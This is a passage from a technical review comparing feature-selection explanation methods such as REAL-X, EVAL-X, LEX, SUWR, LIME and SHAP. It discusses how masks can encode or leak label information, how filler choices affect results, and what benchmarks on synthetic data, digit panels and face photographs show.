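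To check EVAL-X, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of the 11 features. These models gave slightly higher AUROCs than EVAL-X, and REAL-X still came first on all three data sets. But on S1, INVASE moved ahead of L2X (0.767 against 0.759), so small differences under EVAL-X may not be reliable.

Such a check is impossible for images, which have far too many subsets. The MNIST results show larger gaps:

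| Method | Accuracy with own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

These masks differ in size. L2X selected one pixel because Jethani and colleagues kept the smallest masks that preserved the predictor's accuracy, a rule that favours encoding. The EVAL-X column alone therefore does not rank the selections fairly. The gap within each row, seven points for REAL-X and 85 for L2X, is more informative because both predictors receive the same masks.

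Even these gaps may not be due to encoding alone. The predictor in EVAL-X, like the one in REAL-X, was trained on few very small masks and may predict poorly from them. Jethani and colleagues also report that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, and a mask that doesn't change between digits can't encode which digit is shown.

The chest X-ray test used 5,600 images, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. L2X reached an accuracy of 75.0% and BASE-X 74.3% with their own predictors. Their accuracies fell to 54.0% and 51.7% under EVAL-X, which is indistinguishable from guessing on 300 test images. Jethani and colleagues report that REAL-X did better under EVAL-X than the other methods.

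Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected areas were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. The radiologists clearly preferred REAL-X, but the masks again differed in size, and a larger visible area makes a diagnosis easier.

### Encoding under a tight limit

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but the selector can still choose features based on values it leaves out. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) cover this case in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They say an explanation encodes if, given the selected values, also knowing that the selector chose those features changes the probability of the label. A mask that is the same for every input never encodes, even if it selects useless features.

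One of their examples has three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals a with 90% probability when c = 1, and b with 90% probability when c = 0. The relevant set is therefore c and one of the other two. The table compares three ways of selecting a single feature, with EVAL-X scores calculated for a perfectly trained predictor.

| Selected feature | Encodes | TPR | FDR | EVAL-X accuracy | Average log-probability |
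|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a if c = 1, otherwise b | Yes | 0.50 | 0 | 90% | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | 0.25 | 0.50 | 70% | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | −0.69 |

The encoding selector scores highest under EVAL-X, and its accuracy equals the best possible with all three features. Only its log-probability is worse than the full input's, which is −0.33. The selected value matches the label 90% of the time, but the EVAL-X predictor gives a match only a 70% chance because it does not account for the selector having checked c first.

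Puli and colleagues prove that an encoding explanation can never have the best possible EVAL-X score, but it can outscore explanations that do not encode. This matters when a limit on mask size makes the best possible score unattainable. They ran REAL-X with a limit of one feature on simulated data where two features mattered, one of them a control-flow feature. On at least 80% of inputs, REAL-X selected the feature that the control-flow feature pointed to, but not the control-flow feature itself.

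The same happened with images of 64 × 64 pixels divided into four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always selected the decisive animal and left out the colour. So when the selection rate is too low to cover all the relevant features, REAL-X can omit the features that it kept on S1 to S3.

Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for any information the selector's choice gives about the label beyond what the selected values give. In the image test, EVAL-X gave −0.41 to an explanation that showed only the decisive animal and −0.61 to one that always showed the same patch. STRIPE-X reversed the order, giving −0.87 to the first and −0.61 to the second.

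For any pair of an encoding and a non-encoding explanation, a large enough penalty weight ranks the two correctly. But the required weight can differ from pair to pair, and the penalty itself is an estimate from trained models. Puli and colleagues used a weight of 20, which separated their known cases.

They also applied STRIPE-X to explanations by the language model Llama 3, which had to pick out the words behind its judgement of a film review. The reviews contained two adjectives, and some ended with an instruction to swap them. On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 picked the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

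### Selection without leakage

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* distinguishes two kinds of hidden information. A selector has label leakage if knowing that it chose those features changes the probability of the label, given the selected values. Puli and colleagues call essentially the same condition encoding. A selector has feature leakage if the same knowledge changes the probabilities of the unselected values.

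The paper proves that a selector has neither kind of leak if and only if the probability of each mask depends only on the values inside that mask. A correct mask on S1 therefore need not leak. Selecting x1, x2 and x11 whenever x11 is negative meets the condition, because the choice depends only on x11, which the mask includes. Selecting just x1 and x2 in that case doesn't, because the choice still depends on x11, which the mask hides.

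The paper's method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), enforces the condition by revealing features in steps:

1. It starts with no features visible, so its first choice is the same for every input, or random with the same probabilities.
2. It looks at the values revealed so far and decides whether to stop.
3. If it continues, it uses only those values to choose what to reveal next.
4. It never removes a feature from the mask.

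Early selections can look wrong in a benchmark. On SP-MNIST, SUWR has to select some pixels before it can identify which panel contains the digit. If ten of those pixels are in the clothing panel, a mask of 157 pixels has an FDR of at least 0.06. A selector that takes the whole image as input can avoid these false positives by using information that its mask doesn't show.

The condition is especially restrictive at k = 1. If every combination of feature values is possible, a leak-free selector's choice of a single feature can't depend on the input.

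The first experiment in the paper has ten features, each 0 or 1. The label is the square of x1·x2 + x3·x4 + x5·x6 + x7·x8 + x9·x10. With all 1,024 inputs available, the best possible leak-free predictions can be closely approximated for any average number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all beat this limit, so all four leaked. TabNet, which selects and predicts within a single network, predicted perfectly with only two features.

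The second experiment used Syn1 to Syn6, with separate training and test data. These are the averages over five runs on Syn4, which is the same as S1:

| Method | Masks with x11 | TPR | FDR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 0.810 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 0.748 |
| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% | 0.789 |
| INVASE | 56% | 91% | 10.2% | 0.792 |
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% | 0.781 |

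A perfect ranking that selects five features on every input would have a TPR of 100% and an FDR of 20%, and SUWR comes close to this. Its AUROC is also near the 0.818 of a predictor that always receives exactly the relevant features. REAL-X found the relevant features too, but added many irrelevant ones. Its FDR of 41.9% is about four times the 10.7% that Jethani and colleagues report for the same data, so its mask sizes seem to depend heavily on the settings.

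SUWR predicted better than the other methods, even though leakage had helped them in the first experiment. The paper suggests that leaking methods have more ways to overfit, which hurts them on new data. This is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of overfitting from the effects of differences in mask size or training.

### Retraining on masked inputs

Before EVAL-X, Hooker and colleagues proposed a different test, ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the highest-scoring features from every image, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures how far the accuracy falls. A classifier trained on whole images might fail simply because it has never seen images with holes. Retraining avoids this problem, but it also lets the new classifier learn from the shape of the holes.

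Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much a mask's shape reveals about an image's class. They trained a classifier on masks alone, without pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one attribution method, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Attribution methods can therefore produce masks that carry the answer even though they are not trained jointly with a predictor that could learn a code from the masks.

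Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after the removed pixels have been filled in. Rong and colleagues break down the information about the class that is available to the new classifier:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The evaluator wants to measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the image beyond what the mask provides. The second term is the information in the mask. The third, which is subtracted, is the part of the mask's information that the filled-in image does not reveal. If all removed pixels get the same colour, a classifier can easily tell which pixels were removed, so the third term is close to zero and almost all of the mask's information is counted.

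The effect on a method's score depends on whether the evaluator keeps or removes the selected features. If the new classifier sees only the selected features, a code in the mask raises the accuracy and the method looks better. For example, retraining on L2X's single pixels should bring back most of the 96.0%. If the evaluator removes the selected features, the same code keeps the accuracy high and the method looks worse.

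In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a version of Integrated Gradients smoothed with SmoothGrad was the best of four methods in one test and the worst in the other. Across eight methods, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. Filling the masked pixels with a noisy average of neighbouring pixels, which makes them harder to detect, raised the correlation to 0.61. The sampled fillers that LEX can use may help for the same reason.

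Scoring an explanation by removing the features it selects can also reward encoding. In the example with a, b and c, suppose the explanation selects a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. The features left after removal carry no information about the label, so ROAR gives this explanation a perfect score although it omits c. In the image test by Puli and colleagues, ROAR also rated an explanation without the colour patch as highly as one with it.

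ROAR has a separate problem with signed scores. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that removing the highest-scoring features leaves those with large negative scores, which can contain useful evidence about the class. The new classifier learns from them, so the attribution method gets a poor result. This information comes from the remaining values rather than from the mask's shape, so a less visible filler would not remove it.

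Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top features instead of removing them. This solves the problem with negative scores, but it is also the setup in which a method gets a better result if its mask encodes the label. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids this with masks that don't depend on the image or its class, so their shape carries no information about the label.

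### Leaks in LIME and SHAP masks

Masks made from LIME or SHAP scores usually leak too, under the strict definition of feature leakage. Suppose a model adds two independent features with mean zero, so each feature's Shapley value equals the feature itself. A one-feature mask selects the feature with the larger absolute value. If it selects x1 = 0.5, then x2 must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Any rule that keeps the top k scores reveals similar information about the features it leaves out.

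The choice of class can cause a more serious leak. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that if a method explains the true label, its top features can predict that label better than the full input does. This happens when the method gives low scores to evidence against the label, and the mask leaves that evidence out. In the paper's example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but omitting "denies" from a note that the patient denies chest pain could make the chance appear to be 80%.

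Explaining the predicted class instead keeps the masks from outperforming the full input on average, but it can still make the prediction look more certain than it is. Ranking features by absolute score, as Senetaire and colleagues do, should reduce the problem because strong evidence against the class stays in the mask. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath propose a version of SHAP that measures how closely the prediction from a subset of features matches the full prediction across all classes, so no single class determines the scores.

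In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about post-hoc methods, which they call explanatory inversion: scores may depend mainly on the model's output instead of on how the inputs led to it. To test for this, they add a feature at test time that follows the model's output but has no influence on it. A method that gives this feature a high score attributes the prediction to something that resulted from it. In a benchmark with a known relevant set, selecting this feature would be a false positive.

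Their inversion score combines two quantities, R and F:

inversion score = √((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2).

R is the correlation between changes in a feature's score and changes in the model's output when that feature is altered. F measures how well the scores match the features' actual effects. The inversion score runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and it is 0.45 when R = 0.6 and F = 0.8.

The use of R is questionable. In a linear model with independent features, altering a feature changes its exact Shapley value and the output by the same amount, so R is 1. The inversion score is then at least 0.71, even though the explanation is correct. Tan and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP are prone to inversion, but part of this result may come from scores that correctly change with the output. Their remedy, which lowers the scores of features whose attributions vary under small changes to the input, reduced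 inversion by an average of only 1.8% on artificial data.

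## A full comparison: LEX, LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP

Senetaire and colleagues compared LEX with LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP on images, using masks of the same size for every method. On SP-MNIST, at a selection rate of about 10%, LEX selected fewer pixels from the wrong panel than the other three. This result can't be due to mask size, but the methods differed in what they explained, how long their models trained and what they put in place of hidden pixels.

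### The LEX objective

LEX treats the mask as a hidden variable, which the data do not contain and the model has to infer for each input. It has four interchangeable parts:

- The selector gives a probability to each possible mask z, based on the input x.
- The imputation fills in the unselected features, which gives a complete input x̃.
- The predictor outputs a probability for each label, based on x̃.
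- The regularization limits the number of selected features.

Training maximises the sum, over all training inputs, of

log E[p(y | x̃)] − λ·E[R(z)],

where E is the average over masks and fillers, y is the label and R(z) is a penalty that grows with the mask. The first term is the log-likelihood, so training looks for the selector and predictor that make the observed labels most probable. R can also favour masks of a certain shape. One method for text, which Senetaire and colleagues treat as a special case of LEX, adds a penalty that encourages the selected words to be neighbours.

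The main experiments need no penalty because the sampler fixes the mask size. This let Senetaire and colleagues compare all versions of LEX at the same mask size.

In practice, LEX averages over ten sampled masks instead of all possible masks, and fills in the masked features once per mask. The resulting estimate is, on average, slightly below the true log-likelihood. The part of this gap that comes from sampling masks is roughly inversely proportional to the number of masks sampled.

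LEX can explain either the data or an existing model, depending on how the predictor trains and what the target is:

| Regime | Predictor | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Free in-situ | Trains with the selector | True labels |
| Fixed in-situ | Already trained, then held fixed | True labels |
| Self post-hoc | Already trained, then held fixed | The same predictor's output on the full input |
| Surrogate post-hoc | Trains with the selector | Another model's output on the full input |

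All the LEX experiments used true labels. The predictor could change during the selector's training on the artificial data and the panel images, but it was fixed on CelebA Smile.

### Why the filler matters

When the mask hides a feature, the filler has to make the prediction an average over that feature's possible values. For example, suppose that in S1 x11 is positive, x3, x4 and x5 all equal 1, and the mask hides x6. The correct probability that y = 1 is then 0.54, whereas it would be 0.73 if x6 were known to be 0.

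With zero as the filler, the predictor has to output 0.54 when x6 is exactly 0 and about 0.73 when x6 is 0.01. A neural network has difficulty learning such a jump. Senetaire and colleagues cite a proof by Le Morvan and colleagues that the best predictor for constant fillers can be discontinuous in this way. Sampled fillers avoid the problem because the predictor receives an ordinary value of x6 each time and applies the ordinary formula. LEX then averages the results.

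A zero can also encode the sign of the feature it replaces. If the selector hides x11 only when x11 is negative, a zero reveals the sign, because a real value is almost never exactly zero. Ellinson and colleagues prove that a selector and predictor using this code can leave out x11 on half of the inputs without predicting worse. In their tests on S1 to S3, INVASE selected x11 on about 51% of inputs and L2X on about 58%. Hide&Seek, which fills hidden features with random draws, had a median of 100%. A random draw for x11 is positive half the time, so a predictor that relied on the draw would often apply the wrong formula.

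Hide&Seek differs from INVASE and L2X in several other ways, so its success can't be credited to the filler alone. The LEX experiments measure the filler's effect better because they change the imputation and keep the rest of the model largely the same.

### The artificial data sets S2 and S3

S2 and S3 use the same 11 independent Gaussian features as S1 and the same switch, x11. They add a third formula for the probability that y = 1:

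1 / (1 + exp(−10 sin(0.2·x7) + |x8| + x9 + exp(−x10) − 2.4)).

When x7 to x10 are all zero, this probability is 0.80. Changing only x7 raises the probability to 0.97 if x7 is 1 and lowers it to 0.36 if x7 is −1. x8 matters least, since its term has a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 2.0 for the term with x7.

| Data set | Relevant when x11 is negative | Relevant otherwise | Size s |
|---|---|---|---|
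| S1 | x1, x2, x11 | x3 to x6, x11 | 3 or 5 |
| S2 | x1, x2, x11 | x7 to x10, x11 | 3 or 5 |
| S3 | x3 to x6, x11 | x7 to x10, x11 | 5 |

Senetaire and colleagues generated each data set five times, with 10,000 training and 10,000 test samples each time, and tested mask sizes from 2 to 9.

The experiment compared three imputations. The first fills hidden features with zero and trains the predictor together with the selector, as L2X and INVASE do. The second also uses zero but trains the predictor on random masks, as REAL-X does. The third draws from a standard Gaussian, which is the true distribution of the hidden features because the features are independent. These conditions are ideal for sampled imputation and rarely occur in real data.

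### Results on the artificial data

Senetaire and colleagues present their results as plots and describe them mainly by which version did better:

| Data set | Gaussian fillers compared with zeros |
|---|---|
| S1 | Better selection once the mask size approaches 5 |
| S2 | Better selection most of the time above a mask size of 5, but more variable |
| S3 | Better selection and accuracy once the mask size is close to 5 |

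With Gaussian fillers, LEX also selected x11 as soon as the mask size reached the true number of relevant features. All versions of LEX selected features better than SENN, the only scoring method in this experiment. The experiment did not include LIME or SHAP, so these results do not show how LEX compares with either on S1 to S3.

The result on S3 is what one would expect if the main difference were the omission of x11. A selector that always leaves out x11 can still fill a small mask with relevant features, so the omission affects its scores only when the mask has room for all five. These are the best possible results on S3:

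| Mask size | TPR / FDR with x11 allowed | TPR / FDR without x11 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 / 0 | 0.60 / 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 / 0 | 0.80 / 0 |
| 5 | 1 / 0 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| 6 | 1 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.33 |

This can't be the whole explanation. On S1, leaving out x11 already lowers the best possible TPR from 0.80 to 0.63 at a mask size of 3, but the advantage of Gaussian fillers appeared only near 5. Leaving out x11 is also less likely to explain the results with a predictor trained on random masks, because that predictor can't learn a private code. That version may have done worse because zeros make the correct predictions harder to learn.

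The result on S2 is the least certain because it varied more across generated data sets. With five data sets per method and similar spreads, two averages must differ by about 1.5 standard deviations to be significantly different at the 5% level in a t-test.

### The choice of constant

Senetaire and colleagues also tested constants other than zero, from −10 to 9, on S3 with a mask size of 5. Selection and accuracy were much worse when the constant was below −1 or above 1, whether or not the predictor trained on random masks. With random masks, zero worked best on the artificial data, where it is the average of every feature.

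Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant that real features never take, although they used zero in their own experiments. Senetaire and colleagues call this advice clearly suboptimal, and their results on S3 support that view. On SP-MNIST, however, where pixels range from 0 to 1, the best constant for a predictor trained on random masks was 3, which fits the advice. Zero did poorly, probably because it is also the value of a black pixel.

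The choice of constant also changed the shape of the masks. At a selection rate of 5%, Senetaire and colleagues describe the average masks on SP-MNIST as follows:

| Constant | What the average mask resembled |
|---|---|
| −1 | The digit, drawn in both panels |
| 0 | An attempt to recreate the whole image |
| 1 and 3 | The negative of the digit, in the correct panel |

The negative makes sense for a constant of 1, the value of a fully lit pixel. Every hidden pixel then looks white, so showing the black pixels around a digit reveals its outline. With a constant of 0, hidden pixels look black, so the lit pixels are the ones worth showing. The digit is the same in both cases, so a mask shows which pixels help the predictor with a particular constant and is not a general ranking of the pixels.

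The version of LEX that stands in for REAL-X in the main SP-MNIST comparison uses a constant of zero, and a constant of 3 would have made it a stronger competitor. But a user without a known relevant set would have had no direct way to know that 3 selects the best pixels. Masks from the different sampled fillers resembled one another more closely, which is a practical advantage even if a well-chosen constant can match their error rates.

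### Results on the panel images

For SP-MNIST, the main sampled filler was a mixture of logistics. This model learns a set of templates for the whole two-panel image, each with a range of likely values for every pixel. To fill in an image, it works in two steps:

1. It picks a template at random, favouring those that fit the selected pixels.
2. It draws a value for each hidden pixel from that template.

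If the selected pixels look like part of a 7, the filler will usually look like a 7 too. But each pixel is drawn separately from the template, so the result is noisier than a real image.

At a selection rate near 10%, this version of LEX selected fewer pixels from the clothing panel than LIME, SHAP, FastSHAP and the versions of LEX with a zero filler. Since all masks had the same size, its lower false positive and false discovery rates are the same finding. LEX's accuracy was similar to the 97% accuracy of the classifier that the post-hoc methods explained.

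The claim covers only selection rates near 10%. LEX also did best near this rate in the separate comparison with the original set-ups of L2X, INVASE and REAL-X.

On SP-FashionMNIST, where the clothing determines the label, Senetaire and colleagues expected a suitable selection rate to be about 25%. Near that rate, two sampled fillers, the mixture of logistics and one that reuses validation images, did better than filling with zeros. The choice of constant affected the masks less than it did on SP-MNIST, but still more than the choice between sampled fillers.

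### Results on CelebA Smile

On the photographs of faces, the choice of imputation made little difference to the selections or accuracy. Senetaire and colleagues tried filling the missing pixels with a constant, with pixels copied from a random validation photograph, and with pixels generated by the model VAEAC to match those still visible. The value of the constant did not matter either. They also ran LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP on this data set, but do not claim a lead over them.

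The training procedure may explain why the fillers performed alike. On SP-MNIST, a predictor trained together with the selector could learn a code from the masks. On CelebA Smile, the predictor trained for ten epochs (passes through the training data), then stayed fixed while the selector trained for another ten. A fixed predictor can't learn a new code, so there was less need for sampled fillers to prevent one.

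Several other things also changed. The selector chose blocks of 16 pixels, which allowed far fewer masks, and the relevant region was a box around the mouth. Normalising the colours put zero near the average brightness instead of at black. Training LEX on SP-MNIST with a fixed predictor would show how much the training procedure matters.

### What the comparison did not match

The table lists the main differences between LEX and the post-hoc methods on SP-MNIST and how each could have affected LEX's measured lead in FDR.

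| Factor | LEX | Post-hoc methods | Possible effect on LEX's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | True labels | A trained classifier | Larger if the classifier uses the clothing |
| Unit | Pixel | Superpixel for LIME, pixel for the others | Unknown |
| Mask | 100 random samples | Highest scores | Usually smaller |
| Training | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs | Unknown |
| Filler | Several tested | One set-up per method | Probably larger |
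| Use of mask size | Trained for each size | One ranking for all sizes | Probably larger |
| Accuracy | Measured on masked images | Measured on full images | None |

The difference in target is the hardest to judge. The classifier was wrong on about 3% of the images. If LIME's masks were entirely in the wrong panel for those images and perfect for the rest, its average FDR would be only 0.03, so wrong predictions can't explain a large gap. But the classifier may also have responded to the clothing when its prediction was right. Ordinary convolutional networks exceed 99% accuracy on single MNIST digits, so the clothing may have caused some of the errors. The problem could be larger on CelebA Smile, where the classifier was wrong on about 8% of photographs.

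LEX's self post-hoc regime would remove this difference, because its selector would explain the same fixed classifier as LIME and SHAP. If LEX still selected fewer clothing pixels, differences in the model could not be the reason.

The coarse superpixels affect only LIME, and on SP-MNIST they may do little harm on average. The whole digit panel counts as relevant, so even a coarse superpixel adds no errors if it lies inside the panel. On CelebA Smile, a superpixel can extend beyond the box around the mouth, and the part outside counts as an error. This probably raises LIME's error rates, but LEX's blocks can also cross the edge of the box.

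FastSHAP is the method most comparable to LEX on SP-MNIST, because it scores single pixels and its networks have the same architecture as LEX's. A gap between the two can't be due to superpixels, but they still differ in target, filler and training.

With 45,000 training images in batches of 64, LEX's 100 epochs amount to about 70,000 updates of the network, and the classifier's 1,000 epochs to about 700,000. (The appendix gives 48,000 training images, which would change these counts only slightly.) Too little classifier training therefore does not explain why the post-hoc methods lost. Longer training can make a classifier rely more on the right pixels, but it can also lead to overfitting or make the outputs so confident that hiding a superpixel barely changes them. FastSHAP's networks trained for 1,000 epochs each, both here and on CelebA Smile, where the classifier and LEX's predictor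 trained for ten.

Since fillers made such a difference to LEX, they may also matter for the post-hoc methods. Senetaire and colleagues tried many fillers for LEX on SP-MNIST, but describe only one set-up each for LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP. If they chose the mixture of logistics after seeing the error rates, they compared the best of several versions of LEX with a single version of each competitor. Running LIME with the same mixture of logistics would make the comparison fairer.

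The accuracies are not directly comparable either. The post-hoc classifier reaches 97% with every pixel visible, while LEX's predictor sees only a tenth of the pixels and may gain accuracy from information encoded in the mask. Scoring the masks from all four methods with EVAL-X would make the accuracies comparable.

### Later tests on the same data

Later studies do not appear to have reused SP-MNIST or CelebA Smile, so the evidence for LEX's lead on images still comes from the original experiments. S1 to S3 have been used more. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* uses them with the same numbers of training and test samples, but compares selectors with one another.

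Ellinson and colleagues come closest to filling the gap left by Senetaire and colleagues, because they ran LIME and SHAP on all three data sets. They did not test LEX. They used three mask sizes on S1 and S2. The table shows their median TPR / FDR over 20 runs, in percent, along with the results expected from perfect rankings and random masks.

| Data set | Method | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
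| S1 | SHAP | 46 / 34 | 60 / 35 | 72 / 38 |
| S1 | LIME | 30 / 50 | 40 / 50 | 54 / 51 |
| S1 | L2X | 27 / 65 | 36 / 65 | 44 / 65 |
| S2 | SHAP | 48 / 32 | 63 / 34 | 74 / 38 |
| S2 | LIME | 30 / 50 | 41 / 51 | 50 / 54 |
| S2 | L2X | 35 / 53 | 45 / 55 | 53 / 57 |
| Both | Perfect ranking | 80 / 0 | 90 / 12.5 | 100 / 20 |
| Both | Random masks | 27 / 64 | 36 / 64 | 45 / 64 |

SHAP did best of the three at every size, but its ranking was far from perfect. The comparison somewhat favored SHAP, because Ellinson and colleagues tried two versions and kept the one that performed better on the artificial data. That version explained XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, so SHAP's lead over LIME may be partly due to that model.

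On S2, where the number of relevant features varies between inputs, L2X has a higher TPR than LIME at all three sizes, but also a higher FDR.

As in the INVASE paper's results, LIME did no better on S1 at k = 4 than a constant mask of x3 to x6. It also did no better at k = 3 than a constant mask of any three of those features. This may be because LIME's altered inputs also change x11, so each local regression mixes the two formulas. In a single run on each data set, LIME selected x11 on 18% of inputs on average, compared with 81% for SHAP and 45% for random masks of five features.

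At k = 4, LIME's results on both data sets and SHAP's on S2 are within about a percentage point of the INVASE results that Peng and colleagues reprint. SHAP's results on S1 differ by a few points. L2X's TPR on S1, however, is less than half the reprinted value.

Training size may be part of the reason for L2X's poor results. Ellinson and colleagues repeated their experiment with a million training samples instead of 10,000, in one run per data set. These are the results on S3, where every method in the table selected five features:

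| Method | 10,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 53 / 47 | 91 / 9 |
| SHAP | 72 / 28 | 76 / 24 |
| LIME | 51 / 49 | 51 / 49 |

L2X and SHAP swapped ranks although the mask size stayed the same. A comparison at equal mask sizes can therefore favour scoring methods when data are scarce and selectors when data are plentiful. LEX's results on S1 to S3 come from 10,000 samples, and its selector might also improve with more data.

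Results were similar with real features. Ellinson and colleagues used seven variables from Californian housing data and generated labels from a different pair of variables in each of three ranges of longitude, so three features were relevant to each input: longitude and the pair. With three features selected, SHAP had a median TPR of 74%, LIME 56% and L2X 52%, compared with 43% for random masks. Hide&Seek had a TPR of 97% and an FDR of 17%.

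They also compared methods on MNIST images of 3s and 8s. They summed each method's pixel scores within 3 × 3 patches and displayed the four highest-scoring patches, so all methods had the same units and masks of nearly equal size. Every model was at least 99.1% accurate. Only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left arcs that distinguish an 8 from a 3, while LIME's patches missed the important areas. The truly relevant pixels were not known, so this judgement rests on example images.
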